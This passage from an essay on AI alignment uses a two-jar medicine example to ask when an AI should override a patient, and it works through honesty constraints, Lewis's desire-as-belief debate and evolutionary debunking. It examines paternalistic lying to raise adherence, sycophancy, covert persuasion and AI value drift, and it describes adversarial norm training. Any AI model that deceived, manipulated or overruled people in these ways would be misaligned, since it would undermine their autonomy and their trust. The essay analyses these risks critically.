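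His more important objection is that consent should not require rationality at all. A patient who dislikes medicine and wants to try alternative therapies first may be irrational, yet doctors ordinarily treat that patient as competent to decide. A stricter test would probably impose the dominant culture's beliefs on everyone else. Even requiring consistent beliefs would exclude too much, since physics describes light as both a wave and a particle.

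The Witness's mistake, if it is one, is about what God has commanded, unlike the jar patient's. A Witness can therefore accept everything the doctors say about blood loss and still refuse a transfusion. An AI that acted on its own probabilities would need an opinion about that command, as it would with the patient who thinks God forbids jar B. An AI that informs and defers only needs to check that the patient understands the medical risk and really holds the belief. It shouldn't assume the belief from the patient's religion, because Witnesses differ over products such as albumin, a protein taken from blood. *Ethics in the operating room* also notes that patients do not always state their wishes clearly, so the surgeon has to judge how well anyone knows those wishes.

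Doctors usually override Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse transfusions for their children, and Bock agrees because the parents' choice harms someone else. He adds that the church, and presumably God, forgives people who are given blood by force, so a forced transfusion protects the child's life on earth without endangering the child's eternal life.

The same reasoning seems to apply to adults. If God forgives a forced transfusion, then forcing one on an adult Witness would leave them better off even by their own beliefs, but most people would still think it wrong. So the objection to overriding an adult must be partly that the decision belongs to them, and not only that it goes against what they believe is good for them.

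### When the AI may be the one who is wrong

The example of the jars assumes that the AI has the true figures. In practice, an AI can only compare the patient's belief with its own, and either could be wrong.

Let q be the probability that the AI's figures are right, and 1 − q the probability that the patient's are. The AI thinks jar A cures with probability 0.1 and jar B with probability 0.8, while the patient thinks 0.9 and 0.2. The chance of a cure is then:

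jar A: 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.8q

jar B: 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

Jar B is better whenever q is more than 0.5. If q is 0.6, jar A cures with probability 0.42 and jar B with probability 0.56. By this calculation, an AI only slightly more reliable than the patient should prefer jar B.

The threshold is exactly 0.5 because taking the wrong jar lowers the chance of a cure by 0.7, whether the AI or the patient is right. If the AI instead thought that jar A cures with probability 0.5 and jar B with probability 0.6, switching to B would gain 0.1 if the AI is right but lose 0.7 if the patient is. Switching would then be better only if q were more than 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.875. An AI that sees little difference between two options should therefore be slow to overrule someone who sees a large one.

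The AI also has to estimate q, and it may be too confident. If it puts q at 0.6 but is right only 45% of the time in cases like this one, jar A is really worth 0.54 and jar B 0.47. Requiring q to be at least 0.8 before overriding would protect patients against an error of that size. It wouldn't protect them from an AI that was nearly certain of everything, so developers would need to test how often the AI is right when it claims a given level of confidence.

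There are three other possible reasons for a stricter rule.

The first is that the patient may know something the AI doesn't. They may have taken both medicines before, for example. This is really a reason to revise q, and the AI can do so by explaining its figures and seeing how the patient responds. Suppose q starts at 0.9. Among patients for whom the AI is right, 10% still insist on jar A after the explanation, perhaps out of habit. Among those for whom it is wrong, 95% insist, because they remember what happened last time. If this patient insists, q becomes

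0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.49

and jar A is now slightly better. An AI that switched the jars without asking would never have learned this. But if 40% of the patients in the first group insisted, perhaps because they distrust doctors, q would fall only to 0.79 and jar B would still be ahead. The patient's insistence tells the AI very little unless it also asks for their reasons.

The second reason is that one AI may repeat the same mistake with many people. Suppose it gives jar B to a thousand patients and q is 0.6. If its errors were independent from one patient to the next, about 560 would recover. If they all depend on the same figures, either about 800 recover or about 200 do. The average is still 560, compared with 420 if everyone takes jar A, so repetition alone does not change the calculation. Repetition matters if one large disaster is worse than many scattered ones,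 or if it makes mistakes harder to discover. Giving everyone jar B would soon reveal if jar B didn't work, but not whether jar A worked better. If jar A really cured 90% of patients and jar B 80%, about a hundred of the thousand would miss a cure without anyone finding out.

The third reason is that the patient may simply have a right to decide. Followers of Immanuel Kant often hold that denying adults their own decisions, however mistaken, treats them merely as a means to their own good. On that view, q makes no difference, and the AI should defer even at q = 1. A less absolute view counts being overruled as one harm among others. If it is as bad for the patient as losing a chance r of a cure, the AI should override only when

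1.4q − 0.7 > r

With r at 0.35, q has to be more than 0.75. With r at 0.7 or more, the AI should never override this choice.

An AI has good reasons to explain and ask before it acts, because the patient may have information the AI lacks and the AI may repeat its errors. Neither reason might eventually apply if the AI became accurate enough. If it were never wrong, only the patient's right to decide would still protect them from being overruled.

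### Truth as a limit on what an AI may do

An AI that always leaves the last decision to the patient could still lie to them before they decide. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that truth should limit what an AI does, whatever people prefer. In their view, the AI's objective should be competence, which means solving the person's actual problem. Factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness should constrain how it does this, and if no action satisfies all three, the AI can decline.

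They include honesty among the constraints because of what they call the paternalism loophole. People often do better with an inflated view of their prospects, and overconfidence in a treatment can make them more likely to stick to it. An AI that optimized only for results would discover this and start to lie.

Suppose the patient has agreed to take jar B, which cures with probability 0.8 if they finish the course. If the AI tells them the truth, they finish with probability 0.7, which gives a 0.56 chance of a cure. If it tells them that jar B almost never fails, they finish with probability 0.9, which gives a 0.72 chance. A penalty of 0.1 for dishonesty would not prevent the lie, which would still score 0.62 against 0.56 for the truth. A larger penalty would prevent it here but not where more was at stake, whereas a constraint against lying would remove it from the options in both cases.

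Kazeev and Phan call sycophancy and paternalism "mirror images", since a sycophantic AI deceives people to win their approval and a paternalistic one deceives them to improve their results. They would forbid deception even if people's idealised selves endorsed it. An AI following Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, by contrast, might conclude that wiser people would want it to tell some beneficial lies, and would then tell those lies.

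Like an honest doctor, an AI can still choose what to emphasise, how to frame it and when to say it. These choices can be hard to separate from deception. Kazeev and Phan count strategically leaving something out, so that someone abandons a doomed business plan, as deceiving people for their own good. But they allow an AI to give information in stages, which also means leaving some of it out for a while. A reasonable test might be whether the AI would answer truthfully if the person asked about the missing part.

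They accept that some compromise is unavoidable. For instance, an assistant may help write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. They also answer the objection that their limits merely express Western values. They grant that any defence of these limits belongs to some tradition, but point out that the limits do not depend on what a population prefers, because accuracy is judged against reality and honesty against what the AI itself represents as true. They add that accurate information helps with almost any goal.

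That last argument has an exception, because a dying patient whose goal is peace of mind may be better served by a comforting falsehood. If the patient asks for one, Kazeev and Phan's AI must refuse, although it could remain silent. They are right that nobody could fully trust an AI that told such lies, but this concerns what people in general need from AI and does not show that the truth is better for this patient.

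Honesty also can't guarantee that the patient ends up with true beliefs. An honest AI reports its own probabilities, and these mislead the patient when q is low. Kazeev and Phan therefore make accuracy a separate constraint, which they would test with measures such as how accurate the AI's forecasts turn out to be. Honesty doesn't settle who should decide either, since an AI can openly refuse to supply jar A without lying.

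*Constructive Alignment* proposes a weaker rule called epistemic integrity. An AI should not worsen the factual errors behind a person's preferences, and it may help to reduce them where it has reliable evidence:

E[ℰ(bⱼ at time t + 1)] ≤ ℰ(bⱼ at time t), for every belief bⱼ that influences the person's preferences

Here ℰ measures how far a belief is from what the evidence supports, and E is the expected value. The rule covers only factual errors, not moral disagreements, and the paper advises caution where reliable evidence is scarce.

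The patient's error is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 about jar A and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 about jar B. Explaining the figures reduces both errors. The rule also permits saying nothing, which leaves both unchanged, and it even permits some lies. If the AI tells the patient that jar B cures 99% of people and the patient believes it, their error about jar B falls from 0.6 to 0.19.

| What the AI does | Honesty constraint | Epistemic integrity |
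|---|---|---|
| Explains the true figures | Permits | Permits |
| Hands over jar A in silence | Forbids if the silence is meant to win approval | Permits |
| Praises jar A, making the patient surer of it | Forbids | Forbids |
| Says that jar B cures 99% of people | Forbids | Permits |

The rule can also be too strict, because it applies to each belief separately. Suppose learning the truth about jar A makes the patient distrust all medicine, and they now give jar B only a 0.1 chance. The explanation has removed the error about jar A but raised the error about jar B from 0.6 to 0.7. Under the rule, an AI that foresaw this would have to withhold the explanation or find a better one. Epistemic integrity is useful as a minimum, particularly against flattery, but it needs a separate rule against lying.

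### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The developers of the main AI systems publish rules on these questions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. If a user asks Claude to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with, it can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. Users have a right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", which would presumably include which medicine to take. Claude should also consider users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic or dishonest, and should not assume too much about what they "really" want. Under these rules, Claude informs users and then defers to them, with some restraint in guessing what they would prefer if they were better informed.

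The constitution's position on honesty is close to Kazeev and Phan's. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as saying that it loves a gift it dislikes, though it may keep its opinions to itself. Honesty is not one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions, or "hard constraints", but Askell and colleagues want it to work almost like one. One of their reasons is that, because Claude talks to so many people, a lie that seems kind in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

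On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An AI that explained the figures and let the patient choose would serve both values.

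OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, while Anthropic generally ranks ethical conduct, including honesty, above helpfulness to users. For the patient with the jars, both approaches seem to lead to the same conversation. The case is harder if the patient has heard the figures, insists on jar A and asks the AI to help make sure they finish the course. Faithfulness to intent and human agency favour helping, while harm minimisation and care may favour arguing further before helping.

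In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions of the Spec similar in philosophy and in practice, and criticised many of the new examples for having answers that several principles support. Such examples do not show a model what to do when the principles conflict, as they may for this patient.

### How well AI changes minds

Informing a patient and then deferring to them helps only if the information has some effect. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested a difficult case in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was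 still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true, one misleading and none false.

This is an impressive result for beliefs that many people thought argument could hardly change. But an average effect of that size would not help the patient much. If their confidence in jar A fell by a fifth, from 0.9 to 0.72, they would still greatly prefer it to jar B.

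Newer models may be more persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo, but that would not always help people. An AI's knowledge, patience and ability to answer a person's particular reasons help it correct mistakes, but it can also use them to create mistakes.

Suppose a chatbot argued for one economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade anyone. Even a small effect on each of millions of users could decide a close vote, whether or not the policy was good.

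An AI that sincerely tries to inform people can mislead them too, as the jars show. Let s be the share of patients who switch to jar B after hearing its explanation. The average chance of a cure is then:

0.9 − 0.8q + 0.7s(2q − 1)

Greater persuasiveness helps when q is above 0.5 and does equal harm when q is the same distance below it. If s reached 1, every patient would take jar B, whether or not the AI was right. The AI would still be deferring to them, but the outcome would be the same as if it had overridden them all.

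Patients therefore need explanations that persuade them more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Suppose 80% of patients switch when the AI's figures are correct and only 30% when they are wrong. Even with q at 0.5, the average chance of a cure is 0.675, compared with 0.5 if equal shares switched in both cases. An AI can help create this difference by showing the patient the trial results, saying how uncertain it is and suggesting a pharmacist who could check its claims.

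## Whether beliefs about what ought to be are desires, and whether they can be false

A trial could show that the patient with the two jars was wrong about medicine. Suppose instead that the patient is eighty-five, knows the true figures, and turns down both jars because they believe that people over eighty should leave expensive medicine to the young. No trial will show whether this belief is mistaken. How an AI should respond to it depends partly on what kind of mental state a normative belief is.

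If the patient's belief that the young should have the medicine is only a desire for them to have it, then an AI that follows people's normative beliefs is just following their preferences. If the belief can be false, an AI that corrects the patient's figures may have to correct the patient's morals too. Both could be true if desires are themselves a kind of belief, as some philosophers think. Preferences could then be false as well.

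### Lewis's argument

The philosopher David Lewis held that only desires move people to act, and that people use beliefs only to work out how to get what they want. Philosophers call this view Humean, after David Hume. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) discusses an apparent counterexample. A philosophy department must choose between Neiss, an affable old friend, and Meane, who is disagreeable but slightly better at philosophy. One member reluctantly votes for Meane because they believe that hiring Meane would be good, so a belief seems to have overcome a desire. Lewis answers that the wish to have Neiss as a colleague is warm and the wish to hire the best candidate is cold, but both are desires.

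An opponent could say that the cold desire is nothing more than the belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis put this idea into an equation, the desire-as-belief thesis:

V(A) = P(A is good)

V(A) is how strongly a rational person desires A, such as "the last dose goes to a younger patient", on a scale from 0 to 1. P(A is good) is how sure they are that A would be good.

The simpler of Lewis's two arguments against the thesis, in *Desire as belief II* (1996), assumes that people update on evidence by Bayes' rule. It also assumes *invariance*, which means that learning that A is true does not change how much a person desires A. For example, someone who wants the younger patient to have the dose should want it just as much after learning that the patient has had it.

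Now suppose the thesis is correct. Before the person knows whether A is true, their desire for A equals P(A is good). Once they learn that A is true, the thesis still applies, so their desire equals P(A is good | A), the probability that A is good given that it is true. By invariance the two desires are equal, so

P(A is good) = P(A is good | A)

This makes A and "A is good" probabilistically independent. If the person learns that the younger patient had the dose, they become neither more nor less confident that this was good. Someone's beliefs might well have this independence at a given moment, but the thesis requires them to keep it whatever the person learns next.

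Suppose A and "A is good" each have a probability of 0.5 and are independent, so all four combinations are equally likely. A doctor whom the person trusts then says, "If the younger patient hasn't had the dose, it would be good if they did." The person learns that either A is true or A is good, which rules out only the combination in which A is false and would not be good.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
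| A is true and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is true but not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Probability that A is good** | **1/2** | **2/3** |
| **Probability that A is good, given A** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

According to the thesis, the person now desires A to degree 2/3 but would desire it only to degree 1/2 after learning that it had happened. Under invariance, learning this cannot change the degree of desire. A rational person can therefore satisfy the thesis, invariance and Bayes' rule together only in trivial cases, such as being certain from the start, so Lewis gave up the thesis.

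The thesis still fails if it is made less exact. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the gap can be too large for "roughly equal" or "proportional" to cover. If A and "A is good" both start with probability 0.1, the same remark by the doctor raises the probability that A is good to 0.53 but leaves the probability that A is good given A at 0.1.

### Replies to Lewis

Invariance is the easiest assumption to doubt. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, show that it conflicts with Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. In that theory, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be, and good news is less welcome the more a person already expects it. Say a cure is worth 1 more to the patient than staying ill, and the patient thinks a cure has probability p. News of the cure is then worth 1 − p. That is 0.8 when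 p is 0.2, 0.1 when p is 0.9, and nothing when the patient is certain. Measuring desire by what people would give up leads to the same result, since nobody would give up anything for a cure they already have. The patient ranks being cured above being ill throughout, and only the baseline for measuring the cure's value changes.

Lewis argued for invariance on the grounds that a complete description of a possible world includes what is good in that world, so a person valuing the world need not consult their own opinions about goodness. On this argument, a world where pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer for ever would be good, however unlikely the person thinks such a world is. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reply that people can also prefer one standard of goodness to another. An athlete who jumps well and runs badly would prefer a standard of athletic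 merit that favours jumpers, but might prefer one that favours runners on learning that they are about to run a fast race.

Bradley and List also describe cases in which the thesis and invariance are both true. They treat a possible world as a pair of its facts and its values. If the probability of each pair is the probability of the facts multiplied by the probability of the values, then learning facts alone never changes a person's beliefs about values. A report that the younger patient had the dose would leave P(A is good) at 1/2. The doctor's remark changed that probability because it mixed fact with value.

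But people often hear mixed remarks, and they often treat facts as signs of what is good. If a hospital's ethics committee decides to treat the younger patient, someone who trusts the committee will take this as evidence that the decision was right. Bradley and List agree that something must be given up in such cases, and suggest giving up invariance. If the committee's decision is evidence about what is good, we should expect the news to change how a person values the outcome.

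Hájek and Pettit's own solution is to let the meaning of "good" depend on the person's state of mind. Suppose "A is good" means "I approve of A". The person's approval after the doctor's remark is a different fact from their approval before it, so the 2/3 in the table may be the probability of something they no longer mean by "good". Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy, because one can always find some claim with the right probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that a solution can be easy and still succeed. But theirs creates a problem for an AI's designers. An AI that learned which things a person believed to be good would only be learning what the person approved of, so beliefs about goodness would offer no alternative to preferences.

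They have another version in which goodness is the same for everyone, and the right act for a person is the one with the highest expected goodness according to that person's own probabilities. The original patient, who thought jar A cured 90% of people, would then be correct to believe "I ought to take jar A". Once the patient knew the true figures, the same sentence would be false. An AI should still tell the patient the figures, even though the patient's normative belief was true before it did so.

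Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, objects to the table itself. Let H be the claim that something good happens. H would certainly be good, and its opposite certainly would not, so the thesis gives V(H) = 1 and V(not H) = 0. The average value of all the possibilities is then P(H). Dividing the same possibilities by whether A is true must give the same average:

P(H) = V(A) × P(A) + V(not A) × P(not A)

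If the person becomes certain of A, the last term disappears, and P(H | A) = V(A). Under the thesis, V(A) also equals P(A is good), so P(A is good) is the probability that something good happens given A. Learning A cannot change a probability that already takes A as given, and this guarantees the independence that Lewis found impossible to maintain.

Campbell's argument assumes invariance, so it is no use to people who reject it. It also conflicts with another of Lewis's results, that no claim can have a probability that always matches a conditional probability in this way. Campbell replies that this would be a new argument against the thesis, and that philosophers dispute the result.

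Bradley and Stefánsson have a much simpler objection to the thesis. Ann and Bob have fallen off a boat, and a friend on board is almost certain, say 95% sure, that saving Ann would be good. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving Ann alone, so the thesis would put the probability that saving both is good at about 1.9, but no probability can exceed 1. If the thesis were true and six people were in the water, the friend could be at most about 17% sure that saving any one of them would be good. The thesis wrongly equates how sure someone is that a thing is good with how good they think it is.

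### What survives

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed a replacement called desire-as-expectation. A rational person desires A as much as they expect good from it:

V(A) = Σ i × P(the world is good to degree i | A)

Suppose a patient is 99% sure that returning a library book would do 1 unit of good, and 60% sure that an operation would do 50 units. The strengths of their desires should be 0.99 and 30, which are the probabilities multiplied by the amounts of good. Broome argues that Humeans and their opponents can both accept this, since they disagree only about whether people's desires ultimately determine what is good.

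The new thesis, desire-as-expectation, is not entirely secure. Bradley and Stefánsson show that it follows from Jeffrey's theory, but to keep it consistent as people learn things, they have to let the content of claims about degrees of goodness change. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, proved that the thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. Anyone who relies on the thesis must therefore give up one of the other conditions or find a reading of the thesis to which the proof does not apply.

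Still, the formula shows when it matters whether an AI follows beliefs or preferences. It has the same form as expected utility, with goodness in place of what the person cares about. For a perfectly rational person, an AI would reach the same decision whichever it followed. But Bradley and Stefánsson stress that these theses concern what rationality requires, and that ordinary people often violate them. A smoker may expect more good from quitting and still want the cigarette more. For people like that, specifying values by belief differs from specifying them by preference, and Lewis's proof doesn't show otherwise.

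### Desires as beliefs about reasons

In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Alex Gregory makes the stronger claim that wanting to do something just *is* believing that one has a reason to do it. Gregory sets Lewis's argument aside and concentrates on showing that ordinary examples do not refute the claim.

Direction of fit seems to refute the view that beliefs about what ought to be are desires, since a belief should fit the world and the world should fit a desire. Gregory answers that one state of mind can have both directions of fit as long as they concern different things. For example, if a person believes there is a reason to buy a scarf, the belief should fit the facts about reasons, and the world should change so that the person buys a scarf.

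Hunger is another apparent counterexample, because people get hungry whatever they believe. Gregory separates the feeling in the stomach from the desire to eat. Someone on a religious fast may have the feeling without wanting to eat, and someone who orders dessert after a large meal may want to eat even though the feeling is gone.

Sally knows she has good reasons to stop smoking but carries on. Gregory thinks she does want to stop and would say so if asked. On his view, she lacks motivation, because desires don't always motivate people, just as beer doesn't always make people drunk. If he is right, an AI that helped her quit would be serving what she wants as well as what she believes.

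The best evidence for Gregory's view is that people consider reasons when they work out what they want. Someone offered a spare plane ticket to China, for example, thinks about the sights, the food and the weather. *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* (McCormack, 2023) argues that Gregory overestimates how far desires respond to evidence. McCormack prefers the view that a desire is more like a perception, in which something appears good. Something can still appear good to a person who no longer believes it is, as with some cravings.

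If Gregory is right, desires are beliefs about reasons, whereas Humeans expect to reduce such beliefs to desires. Desires could then be false, so an AI that replaces a person's probabilities with its own but leaves their desires alone could no longer justify this by saying that desires cannot be mistaken. The patient's desire to be well would be a belief, presumably a true one.

### What a false normative belief would be

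*The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon, 2021) defines moral realism as the view that moral language means what it appears to mean, that moral claims express beliefs, that some moral claims are true, and that their truth does not depend on anyone's mind or language. Relativists deny the last of these, error theorists deny that any moral claims are true, and expressivists deny that moral claims express beliefs. Each view has its own account of what could be wrong with the eighty-five-year-old's belief.

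For a **realist**, the belief is false if age makes no such moral difference, whatever the patient or the AI's designers think. On this view, the AI should treat the belief as evidence and look for reasons to doubt it. The patient may be wrong about a fact, for example if the hospital has plenty of medicine and refusing it helps nobody. Or the patient may hold a conflicting belief, such as that their own eighty-two-year-old sister should certainly be treated. If neither applies, the AI can offer moral arguments, but it has little basis for overruling the patient, because nobody can check its moral opinions against known answers the way developers can check its confidence about medicines against results.

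Realism also makes it possible to direct an AI at moral truth instead of people's beliefs about it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the option of having an AI do what is morally right and leaving it to work out what that is. The patient's belief would then matter only as evidence of what is right. This avoids building today's moral errors into the AI, but it relies on the AI to find moral truths that people have missed, and people would find it hard to tell a discovery from a malfunction. For example, if the AI concluded that the patient was right about people over eighty, its designers would have to decide whether they or the AI had made a mistake.

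According to **relativism**, a moral claim is true or false relative to someone's standards. If "this is good" means that the speaker approves of it, the patient's belief is false only if the patient misjudges their own attitudes. For example, a patient who repeats what their parents used to say may think about actual people over eighty and find that they don't approve of leaving those people untreated. An AI can help by asking about such cases, but if the patient's attitudes do support the belief, the AI cannot tell them that it is false.

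Relativists have trouble explaining disagreement, because one person's "I approve" and another's "I don't" can both be true. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume they have similar minds can still argue usefully, since a difference in approval is a sign that something has gone wrong in how one of them formed their attitude. An AI could take the same approach when a patient's attitude seems out of character.

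Constructivism, a related view, allows for deeper mistakes. In one version, moral truths are whatever people's attitudes would settle on after a certain kind of reflection with full information. A patient could then sincerely hold a belief that fits all their present attitudes and still be wrong, because they would give it up after such reflection. To correct the belief, an AI would have to predict the result of that reflection, which brings back the difficulties of working out what an informed person would want.

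According to **expressivists**, saying that people over eighty should leave medicine to the young expresses an attitude, as cheering or booing does. In the simplest version of the view, the attitude cannot be true or false. It can still rest on a false belief about how much medicine there is, and it can conflict with the patient's other attitudes. An AI should correct the factual belief, point out the conflict, and otherwise treat the attitude like a preference. On this view, specifying values by normative belief comes closest to specifying them by preference.

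More sophisticated expressivists, called quasi-realists, want to keep the ordinary practice of calling moral views false. For them, an AI that told the patient "that's false" would be taking the opposite side. It could do this openly, but it should not present its view as if it were a trial result.

If **error theory** is correct, every claim that something is good or ought to happen is false. Bradley and Stefánsson compare this to Bertrand Russell's account of "the present king of France is bald". France has no king, so it is false that he is bald and false that he has hair. Likewise, "treating the patient is good" and "treating the patient is not good" could both be false, because both wrongly assume that goodness exists.

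If error theory is true, an AI that set out to correct every false belief would have to talk the patient out of "I should be well" and every other belief about what ought to be. If the patient's desires followed their beliefs about goodness, as the desire-as-belief thesis requires, they would end up wanting nothing. Correcting the patient's figures for jar A helps because the AI can replace them with true ones, but error theory leaves no true moral belief to replace a false one. An error theorist who wants a useful AI would do better to have it serve the patient's preferences and leave false moral beliefs alone unless they lead the patient to harm something they care about.

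### Evolution as a reason for doubt

Even if some moral beliefs are true, people may have acquired theirs in a way that has nothing to do with the truth. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what this would mean for AI. It begins with a thought experiment, adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief might still be true, but they no longer have a reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, the same reasoning applies to values. Natural selection shaped many human values, favouring those that helped people to survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

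Such an argument removes support for a belief without showing that it is false. Suppose an AI gives the patient's view about people over eighty a probability of 0.5, and thinks people are three times as likely to hold such a view if it is true as if it is false. Learning that the patient holds it raises the probability to 0.75. If the AI then finds that people would be just as likely to hold it if it were false, because evolution favoured care for those who could still have children, the probability returns to 0.5.

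Some debunking arguments target specific attitudes, such as the wish for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals, while others target all of morality. Dale and Saad consider an ambitious version on which human values are deeply and irremediably mistaken. If it succeeded, designers could not avoid the problem by telling an AI to follow the true moral theory, because the judgement that it should do so is another human value. An argument this broad also gives people a reason to doubt the argument itself, and Dale and Saad regard such global arguments as the least plausible kind. Adopting relativism or constructivism does not fully protect human values from debunking either. For example, a constructivist who believes that wasting food is always wrong may find that they would give up the belief after reflecting on its evolutionary origins.

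An AI that is unsure which view is true must also decide how to act. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the view that the patient should decline treatment, and 0.4 to the view that age makes no difference. If the first view is true, declining does 1 unit of good, and if the second is true, treatment does 10. An AI that follows the more probable view would support the refusal. One that weighs each view by its probability would compare 0.6 units of expected good from declining with 4 from treatment, and argue for treatment. Dale and Saad discuss both approaches. The first ignores how much is at stake, while the second requires a common unit of good, which the theories may not share.

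Most of their paper concerns how an AI might go wrong when it encounters these arguments. If developers keep the arguments out of training, a capable AI may come across them after release and change its values. If developers train it to respond to debunking arguments, it may learn to respond to bad ones, or to seek out those that lead to values it can satisfy more easily. It may also notice that its own values came from fallible humans who were trying to influence it, which is itself a debunking argument.

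Dale and Saad think an AI should err towards changing its values too little, because responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding correctly would not make a dangerous one safe. But an over-cautious AI would keep whatever moral mistakes its designers gave it, so Dale and Saad also want people to be able to correct it later.

They propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. They describe a test researchers could run with three copies of the language model GPT-4. One would argue as a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they do. Another would argue as a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the third would defend common-sense morality. The researchers would show all three invented evidence that evolution alone explains the belief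 that premature death is bad. They would then ask the three to vote on killing a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without revealing that the person was hypothetical. One vote against would prevent the killing.

The protection this offers depends on how different the members are. If each had a 10% chance of voting for the killing, and their errors were independent, all three would vote for it one time in a thousand. If they made the same errors because they were copies of one model, it would happen one time in ten. Dale and Saad also accept that a parliament that does nothing when its members disagree is a poor choice for driving on a motorway, where doing nothing can be the most dangerous option.

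### Fixed moral prohibitions

Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, describe a system that learns norms from what people tell it. People could therefore teach it that stealing is fine, so Olson and Forbus gave it a few moral principles that teaching cannot override.

The system stores each norm as a type of behaviour, a context and a verdict, such as smoking, in a house, impermissible. It combines what people tell it into a degree of belief in each norm. Before adopting a norm, it checks whether its fixed principles already determine the verdict. If someone says that kicking dogs is good, the system infers from its general knowledge that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it. Its principles forbid harming an agent, so it rejects the claim, however often people repeat it.

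Olson and Forbus tested the system with a questionnaire that psychologists use to study moral development. For each misdeed it describes, respondents say whether it is acceptable, why it is bad, and whether it would become acceptable if an authority said so. People usually say that an authority's permission would make it acceptable to eat with one's fingers but not to hit someone.

They collected 133 descriptions from earlier studies, of which 109 were unique (34 moral and 75 conventional). Then they reversed all the verdicts to create an "Inverted World", where hitting people, talking back to teachers and eating with one's fingers are obligatory. They trained two versions of the system on this material, one with the fixed principles and one without.

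| Test items | With fixed principles | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Moral items judged correctly | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| – covered by a prohibition | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| – covered by the obligation to help | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Inverted World conventions learned | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The version without principles accepted every lesson, including that killing was permissible. The version with principles rejected every lesson that a prohibition covered and still learned all but one of the harmless conventions. The exception was talking back to a teacher, which it classified as harm. It gave the expected reason for 26 of its 28 correct moral judgements. In one of the other two, it condemned coercing someone with a gun as harm instead of as a restriction of freedom.

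The system did badly on helping because, in the logic it used, an obligation to help does not imply an obligation to help in any particular way. It could not conclude from "one should help" that one should help an injured person. A ban on all harm, however, does imply a ban on every particular kind of harm. If a patient's AI had learned false norms in this way, the patient could rely on it not to hurt them but could not rely on it to bring their medicine.

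Olson and Forbus chose the principles themselves, drawing on research into moral development. The principles forbid harming an agent, being unfair, hindering someone's freedom and hindering their access to resources, and they include an obligation to help. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether an item was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus relabelled it to match these principles. The scores therefore measure how reliably the system applied its principles under hostile teaching, not whether the principles are correct.

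Olson and Forbus are realists, and write that "some acts are wrong, full stop". If they have chosen the right prohibitions, people should want a system that won't unlearn them. But the mechanism would protect a false prohibition just as firmly. Had its designers believed that nobody should give medical treatment to people over eighty, the system would have rejected every correction from doctors and patients.

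Even a sound prohibition can give the wrong answer when it is too broad. A surgeon has to cut a patient to cure them, so the system would conclude both that the surgeon must cause harm and that the surgeon must not. Olson and Forbus welcome such contradictions because they reveal moral dilemmas, which a system might resolve by comparing degrees of harm. Jar B would raise the same problem if it had side effects, and the AI would need to know how much harm a cure would justify before handing over the jar.

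## Contradictions among one person's beliefs

Telling a surgeon both to cause harm and not to cause it gives the surgeon nothing to act on. An AI that treats a person's beliefs as a standard has the same problem whenever those beliefs contradict one another. Suppose the patient with the two jars believes three things:

- "I should follow my doctor."
- "I should take only what I choose myself."
- "My doctor prescribes B, which I do not choose."

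Combined with the prescription, the doctor belief implies that the patient should take B, while the choice belief implies that the patient should not, so whatever the AI does with jar B will go against something the patient believes.

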